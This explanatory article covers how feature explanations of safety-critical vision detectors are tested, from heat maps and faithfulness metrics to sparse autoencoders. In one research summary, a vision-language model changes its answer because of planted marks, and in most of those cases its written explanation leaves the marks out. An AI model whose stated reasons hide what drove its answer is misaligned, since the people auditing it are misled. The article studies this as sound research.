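# Evidence needed to trust feature explanations of safety-critical vision models

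## Vision detection models and what an explanation of them claims

A vision detection model is a neural network that predicts whether an image contains a target, such as a forged face, a tumour, a pedestrian, or a worker standing too close to an excavator. The network learns its decision rule from labelled examples rather than being given one by engineers, and the rule is spread over millions of numbers that nobody can read directly. Interpretability research tries to recover the rule from those numbers. For a single image, the result is often a sentence like "flagged as fake because the face boundary is blurred". This sentence contains four claims, any one of which can be false while the other three are true.

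### From image to score

Many current models start by cutting the image into squares. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known of these, the Vision Transformer. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. Each of these patches holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The model multiplies these values by a learned matrix to get a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position in the image. It also puts an extra vector, the classification token, at the front of the sequence. This token belongs to no patch, and the model uses it to gather information for the final answer.

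The sequence then passes through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of cheek can include information about the hair next to it. A small network then transforms each vector separately. The list of numbers for one patch at one layer is called an activation. The smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so a single photograph produces about 1.8 million numbers (197 vectors × 768 numbers × 12 layers). After the last layer, the classification head turns the classification token into a score.

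None of those 1.8 million numbers has a label. The simplest tool for finding out what they encode is a linear probe. A researcher takes the activations h of one layer for a few hundred faces, marks each face as blurred or sharp at the boundary, and fits a list of weights w and a constant c so that the weighted sum w·h + c is high for blurred faces and low for sharp ones. If the sum also separates faces that weren't used in the fitting, then boundary blur is readable from that layer. The probe establishes only that the information is there, and Zhou (2026) warns in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* that this can be true without the model using it.

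An image classifier gives one score per category for the whole image, such as 0.91 for "fake". An object detector also has to locate objects, and their number varies from image to image. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The network proposes a large, fixed number of boxes, each with coordinates, a score for every category and a confidence. A clean-up step then deletes duplicate boxes, and a confidence threshold discards most of the rest. The detector can therefore miss a pedestrian because the network never proposed a good box, because the clean-up step deleted that box, or because its confidence fell just below the threshold. An explanation of the miss has to specify which of these happened.

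A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together. Some VLMs, such as CLIP, only score how well a picture matches a caption, while others answer in words. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides a modern VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connecting mechanism in Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, is a small network that compresses each 2 × 2 block of visual features into a single token, the unit in which a language model handles text. In the previous generation, Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors enter the language model's context like the vectors for any other token (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

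Such a model outputs words, so a score has to be constructed. Zhou prompts the model to say whether a worker is in danger from an excavator, using exactly one word, HAZARD or SAFE. The score is the log-odds of the two answers, S = log(P(HAZARD)/P(SAFE)). If HAZARD is four times as probable as SAFE, S is log 4, or about 1.39. At S = 0 the two are equally probable, and the answer changes as S crosses 0. One of Zhou's two models splits HAZARD into three tokens and keeps SAFE as one, so the calculation has to use the probabilities of whole words.

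### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

A score becomes a decision once somebody picks a threshold. Take ten faces and the scores that an imaginary detector gives them:

- five fakes: 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30
- five real faces: 0.65, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05

Sensitivity is the share of fakes that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of real faces that it clears. Moving the threshold to raise one lowers the other.

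| Threshold | Fakes flagged | Sensitivity | Real faces cleared | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 0.68 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 5 of 5 | 100% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random fake face scores higher than a random real one. The fake scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. Dividing every score by 100 would leave it at 0.88, although a detector with its threshold at 0.5 would then flag nothing. They add that no AUROC value is high enough to make a model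 "useful" by itself.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let p be the probability that a tumour is malignant, B the benefit of extensive surgery if it is, and C the harm of that surgery if it is not. Operating is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C). Van Calster and colleagues report that a 10% threshold is commonly recommended for ovarian tumours. This implies B = 9C, so doctors accept up to nine needless extensive operations for each malignant tumour they treat this way. When asked what range of thresholds they would consider, clinicians from different countries arrived at 5% (19 needless operations per malignant tumour) to 40% (three for every two). The calculation also assumes that one in ten tumours with a score of 10% is malignant, which a good AUROC does not guarantee.

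A detection task is safety-critical when misses or false alarms can injure people or do them serious harm, and the two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. A missed forgery keeps circulating, while a false alarm from a detector used in journalism or forensics can, as *Déjà VAE* (2026) notes, lead to a false accusation against a real person. In a car, a miss can kill a pedestrian, and a false alarm can cause hard braking in traffic for no reason. The Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a feature called "action suppression", which held back braking for one second after the system detected an emergency, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's engineers had added it to avoid extreme manoeuvres after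 false alarms. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the death was a human operator distracted by a phone, not action suppression.

Regulators also have to consider both errors. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) includes a no-contact requirement for pedestrians and a section on false activation. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that in April 2026 it was still unclear whether and when US carmakers would have to comply.

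### Shortcuts

Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC measure how well a model's answers match the correct ones, but they don't show which cues the model used. A model can score well by relying on the wrong cue. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls this a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that does well on the standard test but fails when conditions change.

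A toy example is a network that learns to tell stars from moons. It could use shape, the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller, or position, since the training images always show stars in the top right or bottom left. All three rules succeed on test images drawn in the same way as the training images, so telling the rules apart requires images that break the pattern, such as a star in the top left. The same problem occurs in less artificial cases. A network that recognises cows by the grass under them fails on a cow on a beach. A pneumonia classifier detected which hospital a scan came from, for instance through a metal token in the picture, and combined that with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

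Fake-image detectors can also learn a shortcut from file formats. Many data sets store real photographs as JPEG files, which lose detail in compression, and generated images as PNG files, which do not. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found that detectors trained on such data relied partly on signs of JPEG compression, so compressing a fake made it more likely to pass as real. The problem persists. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that compression seemed to improve detection, an implausible result that it attributes partly to the same mismatch in file formats.

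Explanations are worth having even for a detector with excellent test scores, because the detector may be relying on a cue like the file format. A correct explanation would expose that cue, but an incorrect one with a plausible label like "boundary blur" would hide it.

### Four claims in one sentence

The blur example comes from Sahoo and Junkin (2025). *The Deepfake Detective* lists boundary blur, the soft edge where a synthetic face meets its background, as a common artefact of fake faces, and suggests that a single unit of a sparse autoencoder might encode it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-describes activations using a few active units out of many. Researchers call a unit, together with the concept people attach to it, a feature. If a content moderator reads that the model flagged a portrait because the face boundary is blurred, what would have to be true for that explanation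 to be correct?

First, the feature would have to be a repeatable property of the model, which is the claim of stability. Suppose the researchers retrain the autoencoder on the same activations from a different random start and get three blur units instead of one, for blur at the jaw, the hairline and the ears. The original unit did respond to blur, the verdict did depend on it, and it behaved the same way on images in service. But the statement "the model has a boundary-blur feature" was partly a description of one training run, and a second auditor who looks for that unit will not find it.

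The label also has to be right. The claim of meaning is that the unit responds to blur and not to something that accompanies blur. The tool that made the fakes might leave both a soft edge and a slight jump in colour between face and neck, and the unit might respond to the colour. The unit could still reappear in every training run, the verdict could still depend on it, and it would keep working in service as long as the fakes came from the same tool. But the label "blur" would be wrong, and sharpening the edge would not change the score. Repeating the training cannot reveal this error. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of work on language models, also point out that recurrence across runs does not show that a feature's label is correct.

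To claim that a model uses a feature is to claim that its decision depends on that feature. A model could contain a unit that responds only to boundary blur, both on test images and in service, while its decision depends entirely on the texture of the eyes. Setting the unit to zero would leave the score at 0.91. A linear probe would still find blur in this model, so a probe result alone cannot show that the model made its decision because of blur.

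These claims must also transfer to the images that the system processes in service. For example, if every fake in the test set is a face swap with a soft seam, the blur unit may drive the verdict on each one. In service, however, most fakes might come from a generator that draws the whole picture at once and leaves no seam. If the model catches some of these through another cue and the blur unit does not activate, the explanation is correct about the test set but describes almost none of the decisions that people act on. New generators are a common problem for detectors. *Deepfakes* (2025) notes that many detectors do poorly on images from generators they were not trained on, despite very high reported detection rates.

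Lamsiyah and colleagues make similar distinctions for language models. They ask separately whether a method recovers the underlying structure, whether a feature's description is accurate, whether the original model uses the computation described, and whether the feature is useful for some task. Usefulness is a looser requirement than transfer, because a feature can help someone build a better detector without explaining any of the existing detector's decisions.

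Researchers usually lack the evidence to say that a model gave a certain output "because" of a feature. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort the evidence into three levels, following Judea Pearl's work on causality. A list of the images that activate a unit shows an association. An experiment that removes the unit and records the score shows the effect of that intervention on the images tested. "This portrait would have passed if its boundary had been sharp" is a counterfactual about one case, and evidence from a lower level is not enough to support it. A researcher can edit the portrait and run the model again, but it is hard to change the blur and nothing else. Papers often leave the assumptions behind their causal language unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions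 for Causal Claims*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section dedicated to these assumptions.

### Plausible, faithful, and still only one decision

Boundary blur is an appealing explanation because anyone who has seen a bad face swap has seen the seam, and it would be just as appealing if the model were actually detecting JPEG compression. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. In the terms above, faithfulness mostly concerns meaning and use.

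Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve people's work without being faithful. Their counterexample is an imaginary system that explains its answers by highlighting random content words in a text when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a plausible but unfaithful explanation shown to someone, such as a judge, who takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

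They also think strict faithfulness is a "unicorn", and that it is more sensible to ask how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs. That is probably the right standard for detectors too, but nobody has solved the problem of measuring it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and that the results can vary across tasks and models.

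Even a perfectly faithful explanation covers only one decision. Many phones have a portrait mode that blurs the background and can also soften the edge of the face. If the detector flags such a photograph, "because the face boundary is blurred" may be true in all four respects even though the photograph is genuine. The explanation helps the person reviewing the flag, but it does not show how often the detector makes this mistake.

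People also tend to get explanations only for the images a detector flags. When the detector misses a forgery, nobody asks for an explanation, so explanations of flagged images, however many and however faithful, give no information about sensitivity, the share of forgeries the detector catches. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish internal validation, on data from the same population as the training data, from external validation, on data from another place, time or setting. Finding out how many forgeries get through requires external validation, which here means collecting images from where the system will run, establishing independently which ones are fake, and counting how many of those the detector misses.

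## Heat maps and written reasons, and how their faithfulness is tested

Before researchers applied sparse autoencoders to detectors, the usual explanation of an image model's decision was a heat map, a copy of the image coloured to show how much each region contributed to the score. Vision-language models introduced another kind, the reasons a model writes alongside its answer. Both are easy to produce and believe, so researchers have developed tests of whether they are faithful. Several tests now used on sparse features were first developed for heat maps.

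### How to compute a heat map

Grad-CAM builds a heat map from values inside a convolutional network, an older type of image model that slides small filters across the picture. A layer of the network produces a stack of small grids called channels. Each value in a grid, called an activation, measures how strongly the channel responds to some pattern at that location. Grad-CAM calculates the gradient of the class score with respect to each activation, meaning how much the score would change if that activation rose slightly. It averages the gradients over each channel to get that channel's weight. The heat at a location is the weighted sum of the activations there, as Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) summarise in *RISE*. If a soft-edge channel has weight 0.5 and a skin-texture channel has weight 0.1, a location where their activations are 2 and 1 gets a heat of 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1.

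RISE, their own method, needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It hides random parts of the image, records the score each time, and gives high importance to pixels that tended to be visible when the score was high. With N random masks, the importance of pixel λ is

S(λ) = (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

Here f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) is the score for the image under mask i, Mᵢ(λ) is 1 if the mask leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it hides it, and E[M] is the average visible share. The masks start as random 7 × 7 grids, which the method enlarges, smooths and shifts. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another. When a classifier reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, their map showed that the evidence for "cow" came from the black sheep.

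An object detector has no single score to follow, because it proposes many boxes and masking changes all of them. D-RISE, which Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, compares the detection under study with every box proposed for the masked image:

s = box overlap × class similarity × objectness

Box overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Class similarity is the cosine between their lists of class probabilities, and objectness is the network's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind. The score is the product of these three values, so one low value makes it low. A box with an overlap of 0.8, a similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5 scores 0.36, while a box in the wrong place, with an overlap of 0.3 and the same similarity, scores 0.24 despite a higher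 objectness of 0.9. D-RISE weights each mask by its highest score and then adds up the masks as RISE does. With 5,000 masks, this took about 70 seconds per image for the YOLOv3 detector.

D-RISE can also explain a missed detection, since a researcher can draw the target box by hand. In one case, the detector missed a backpack, but the map still highlighted its straps. This suggests that the network picked up the relevant evidence and lost the object later, perhaps in the step that deletes duplicate boxes.

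### Deletion and insertion

If a heat map is faithful, hiding its hottest regions should quickly lower the model's score. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important, records the score after each step, and measures the area under the resulting curve, where a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

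An imaginary fake-face detector receives an image with four patches: seam, eyes, hair and background. Map A ranks them in that order, and map B ranks them in reverse.

| Patches removed or added | Deletion, map A | Deletion, map B | Insertion, map A | Insertion, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
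| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Area under curve | 0.275 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.275 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area under the curve for that step is 0.25 times the average of the scores before and after it. Map A does better on both tests, as it should, because this detector relies mostly on the seam.

*EIVE* (2026), which proposes a heat-map method for transformer-based detectors, reports cases where its own maps do better on the insertion test and a masking-based rival's maps do better on the deletion test. It suggests that the rival's maps cover more of the surroundings. If a team reports only one of the two tests, the choice of test can therefore determine which method ranks higher.

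### Images unlike any in training

The main objection to masking tests is that a photograph with grey squares in it is unlike anything in a normal training set. When the score falls after a deletion, the model may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be reacting to the grey square. The objection applies equally to the maps that RISE and D-RISE produce by masking. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2018, noting that a classifier may report a balloon if the first region inserted on a plain canvas happens to be oval. They therefore started insertion from a blurred image, but kept a constant fill for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings.

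The result of a deletion test can depend on how patches are removed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applied several heat-map methods to a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans, and repeated the test with different ways of removing a patch. With black fill, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random ranking scored 0.355, so the test barely separated them. With attention masking, which makes the transformer skip the patch, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random ranking scored 0.512. Gradient Attention Rollout was narrowly ahead of Grad-CAM with black fill, Grad-CAM was ahead with white, and the two tied under attention masking.

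Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled option. It is probably better than painting patches black, but a model trained on complete scans has not seen scans with missing patches either. Their classifier was also right on only 57% of test scans, so the ranking of methods may not hold for a more accurate classifier.

Another way to answer the objection is to retrain the model. In remove-and-retrain, a test Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018, researchers delete the top-ranked pixels from the training images and train a new classifier on what is left, so grey squares are a normal part of its training data. If the map found the informative pixels, accuracy should drop steeply as more pixels are deleted. Several popular methods did about as well as random rankings, but the masking-based maps in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model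 Interpretability* (2020) passed the test.

Remove-and-retrain can give a correct map a low score because the retrained classifier is a different model from the original detector. Suppose fake faces have both a soft seam and odd eye texture, and the original detector uses only the seam. A perfect map would mark the seam for removal, but the new classifier would learn to use the eye texture, so accuracy would hardly fall. A later test called ROAD avoids retraining and tries to fill the removed areas with more natural values.

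Comparisons can mislead even when the same fill is used throughout. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) applied D-RISE and a deletion test to 300 pedestrians from each of two driving datasets, PIE and JAAD. On PIE, the average area under the deletion curve was 0.083 for the least confident third of detections and 0.200 for the most confident third. Since a smaller area counts as more faithful, the least confident detections seemed to have the better explanations. Much of this difference arises because a curve that starts at 0.3 usually has less area under it than one that starts at 0.8. The correlation between the area and the starting score was 0.82 on JAAD and 0.70 on PIE.

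Florez-Zela then compared only detections with similar starting scores. With the same detector and method, the maps were still less faithful on PIE than on JAAD across the middle of the score range. A faithfulness score from one set of streets is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness on another. The 600 pedestrians were all ones the detector had found, so the study doesn't show anything about explanations of misses.

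When a fake-face detector's score is already close to 1, removing evidence from the image may hardly change it. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, replaced the usual deletion score, which measures that change, with a measure based on the ranking of regions. In an analysis of two convolutional detectors, Grad-CAM's faithfulness by this measure rose with the detector's ability to separate real from fake faces (r = 0.94). If this holds more widely, heat maps are least reliable on fakes from unfamiliar generators, where a human reviewer most needs help.

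### Randomising the network

A heat map that explains a network should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the top layer's weights with random numbers, recomputed the map and compared it with the original. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights remained. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

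Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from Guided Backprop, a popular method at the time, barely changed even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training. They had looked convincing because they outlined the bird in the photograph. The results for Integrated Gradients were harder to interpret. The bird stayed visible, but the pattern of positive and negative contributions stopped correlating with the original almost immediately.

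D-RISE passes the weight test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its transformer maps do too. A map that passes depends on the network's weights, but it can still highlight the wrong region. Researchers have since also used random baselines for sparse autoencoders.

### Cases with a known answer

A better test would compare a map with a known correct answer, and the easiest substitute for that answer is a box a person has drawn around the object. The pointing game counts how often the map's hottest point falls inside this box. For YOLOv3, D-RISE scored 97% and Grad-CAM 52%. But for the network that recognises cows by the grass, a faithful map should highlight the grass, which would count as a failure in the pointing game. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) therefore reports agreement with annotated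 regions separately from its masking results.

Researchers can plant a cue in the training images to get a better idea of what a faithful heat map should show. Petsiuk and colleagues put a coloured dot at a corner of every box containing a fire hydrant or a stop sign, and trained YOLOv3 on the altered images. On unaltered photographs, its precision for these two classes was 11% and 13% lower in relative terms. A dot on an empty background could make the detector report a hydrant, which confirmed that it had learned the cue. The D-RISE map for that false alarm highlighted the dot.

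A small, bright dot is among the easiest cues for a heat map to reveal. Traces of JPEG compression are harder to show because they run through the whole image, leaving no particular region to highlight. Even when a heat map highlights a specific region, it may not show which feature there the detector used. For the blurred face in the previous section, it would highlight the jawline whether the detector responded to the soft edge or to the jump in colour beside it.

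### Limits on attribution

Feature attribution methods give each input a share of the model's output. A "feature" here is an input such as a pixel, not a unit of a sparse autoencoder. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are complete and linear. Completeness means the shares add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output on a baseline, such as a black image. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the share it would get from its own function alone.

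Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that these properties don't support the conclusions people usually draw. Two models that each take a single input show why. The input is 0.5 and the baseline is 0, so completeness fixes each attribution at f(0.5) − f(0). Model A's output rises from 0.3 at the baseline to 0.8 at an input of 0.4, then stays flat. Model B's output stays at 0.3 until the input reaches 0.4, then rises steeply, passing through 0.8 at an input of 0.5. Both attributions are 0.5, but a small change to the input has no effect on A's output and a large effect on B's.

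The theorem generalises this to any two ways that a model might behave near an image, showing that there are models that behave in each way and have the same attribution. Any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between the two behaviours therefore has specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, which is no better than guessing. The proof assumes that the input can vary around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of the image. It also assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to behave one way near the image and another way further away, which is true of ordinary neural networks.

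This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the three image datasets, simpler methods did no better.

Exceptions include linear models, for which all the common methods work, and very small changes, for which the plain gradient is reliable. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM and RISE, because their values need not add up in the way it requires, but that doesn't make them reliable, and there is no general proof of when masking methods work. The recommended alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and query the model directly. For example, about 20,000 runs can test whether a model's output depends on ten pixels that might hold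 a watermark, with perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof about correlated inputs. If two equally good models rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders, no single ranking of the pair can be faithful to both models. An explanation that stays the same for both must therefore leave the pair unranked. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so fine-grained rankings of pixels deserve particular suspicion.

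### When the model writes its own reasons

*Saliency-R1* (2026) applies a masking test to vision-language models by deleting the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how much less probable the model's own response becomes. Many users will read the written reasons rather than the heat map, and these need a different test. A common one is to plant a cue that changes the answer and then check whether the reasons mention it.

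In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour of a polygon. For 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly, they repeated the question after adding marks to the image that suggested a wrong colour. The model chose that colour in 44 scenes, and in 40 of those its explanation did not mention the marks. Only the marks had changed, so these 40 explanations omitted what had caused the model to switch its answer.

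Adding a misleading text hint made the model's explanations look more honest but its answers worse. It chose the wrong colour in 49 of the 50 scenes, and in only 6 of those was its explanation silent about both the text and the marks. In 35 of the 49, the explanation mentioned the text but not the marks. With the hint, three of the four models tested made more errors on this task but fewer silent ones. Asking the model to cite visual evidence and acknowledge any cues didn't reliably help either. On 40 matched scenes, this cut silent errors from 6 to 0, but total errors stayed at 39.

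An auditor therefore can't treat faithful written reasons as evidence that misleading cues have little effect on the model. The test also covers only the cues that researchers think to plant, so it may miss accidental shortcuts, like the metal token in the hospital scans.

A model's written reasoning can also influence its answer. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, inserted one false statement about the image at the start of the reasoning of ten open models. On natural scenes that the models could solve unaided, accuracy was 94% after a neutral statement, but the models recovered the right answer 50% of the time after a false one, although the image was available throughout. When the evidence was text instead of an image, they recovered 86% of the time. A hazard detector that starts its reasoning with "the worker is behind the barrier" might answer SAFE because of that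 sentence, even if the image shows otherwise.

In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can reach a correct answer through written steps that misdescribe the image. They separate the steps that describe the image from those that reason about it, and use other vision-language models to check the descriptions. They call what they measure "visual faithfulness". It differs from faithfulness to the model's computation, because a description can be accurate and still play no part in the answer.

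### Should anyone keep trying?

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should give up explaining black-box models to end users after the fact. Their evidence includes experiments in which explanations made people rely more on wrong answers, and a photograph of a dog for which the heat maps explaining "husky" and "flute" were almost the same.

They also argue that an explanation is a second model that stands in for the first. If it captures the first model completely, the first model is interpretable and needs no separate explanation. If it doesn't, somebody has to explain the gap with a third model, and so on without end.

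This dilemma seems weak, because it treats a partial explanation as worthless until somebody has explained the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees is more useful here. A harder problem for detectors comes from a study of text used in neuroradiology, cited by Afroogh and colleagues. Removing the highlighted words sharply reduced the model's performance, so the explanation passed a deletion test, but experts found that the highlights often missed the clinically decisive terms. This result alone doesn't show whether the model used the wrong evidence, the explanation was incomplete, or the deletion test was too weak.

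Karimi, one of the critique's co-authors, argues for continuing in *Position* (Karimi, 2026). He claims that a correct explanation exists, namely the causal model that governs the system, and that disputes persist because the field has neglected it. Detectors are relatively well suited to the search for such a model, since researchers can change any part of a network and run it again. But a detector's flag can be wrong even when the explanation for it is correct, as with the genuine portrait-mode photograph. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) addresses this gap between explanation and justification, among other objections.

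The disagreement is narrower than the critique's title suggests. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools help developers debug models, and they support continued research on model internals. For users, they would rely on experts to test and certify a system's outputs, much as doctors used paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works. Such testing would have caught the hydrant detector's lower precision on ordinary photographs, but engineers needed the heat map and the experiment of moving the dot to learn what to fix.

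## How a sparse autoencoder splits activations into features

Heat maps can't separate two cues in the same place, such as the soft edge and the colour jump at a jawline. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the model's activations, and the obvious way to start is to look at each number in them separately.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A neuron is a single unit of a network, and its activation on a given input is one number. Some neurons in image models have an obvious meaning, such as those that respond to curves at a particular angle. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes the most famous one, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a fake-face detector relied on a neuron like that, no one could tell from its activation alone what the detector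 had found.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has neurons, because each concept has a direction in activation space instead of a neuron of its own. Imagine a layer with two neurons, so that every activation is a pair of numbers, and three concepts with these directions:

- soft edge: (1, 0)
- colour jump: (0, 1)
- odd eye texture: (0.6, 0.8)

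The first neuron is active for both a soft edge and odd eye texture, so it is polysemantic. If only one of these concepts is present at a time, the direction of the activation still shows which one it is, so superposition works best for concepts that rarely occur together. More neurons also help, because random directions tend to overlap less in a space with more dimensions. The dot product of two directions (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) measures this overlap. It is 0.6 for soft edge and eye texture, but typically only about 0.04 for two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions. A layer with 768 neurons therefore has room for far more than 768 directions that barely interfere with each other.

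The linear representation hypothesis generalises this picture. It holds that an activation h is roughly a sum of concept directions d, each multiplied by a number z for how strongly the concept is present:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) list three conditions that usually accompany the hypothesis: there are many more directions than numbers in h, the directions are nearly at right angles, and only a few of the z values are above zero for any one input. They stress that a set of directions can meet all three conditions without matching any concept a person would recognise. Some concepts may not be single directions. The angle of a head, for instance, might trace a curve.

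Superposition is only one possible cause of the polysemanticity observed in neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes others, and the simplest is that the concepts are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. In a layer with two neurons, two concepts with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) would make both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts. Rotating the axes would be enough to separate them. The network might also represent concepts non-linearly, or its representations might contain nothing that deserves to be called a "feature".

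### Encoder, sparsity rule and decoder

If the hypothesis holds, the task is to find the directions d and the values z from activations alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces this problem, which predates modern AI, to neuroscientists who broke each natural image into a few basic signals and found a surprising match between those signals and cells in the visual cortex. Their methods usually run a separate search for the z values of every h. In the Vision Transformer described earlier, each photograph gives 197 vectors per layer, so a million photographs would need 197 million searches per layer.

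A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with one quick calculation, the encoder, followed by a decoder that rebuilds the activation:

z = σ(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder subtracts a typical activation, b_pre, from the input activation. For each unit of the autoencoder, called a latent, it then takes the dot product of the result with a row of learned weights and adds a constant. The sparsity rule σ sets most of these values to zero. Each latent also has a direction, which is a column of W_dec, and the full set of directions is called the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, sums the results and adds b_pre back.

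Training adjusts the weights to make a loss as small as possible. For the basic version, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give it as

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values times a constant λ, so a larger λ forces more latents to zero. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making the latent values tiny and the directions long, without setting more latents to zero. Many versions add a term to revive "dead" latents that never activate.

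The training loss includes neither concept names nor the detector's classification. After training, people or a language model name each latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Because the loss doesn't include the classification, hundreds of latents can represent hair and background without affecting whether the detector classifies a face as fake.

### One activation, three directions

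Ignoring the constants, the simplest encoder would use the dictionary directions as its weights. If the dictionary consists of the three directions above and the activation is (3, 1), the dot products are 3 for soft edge, 1 for colour jump and 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 for eye texture.

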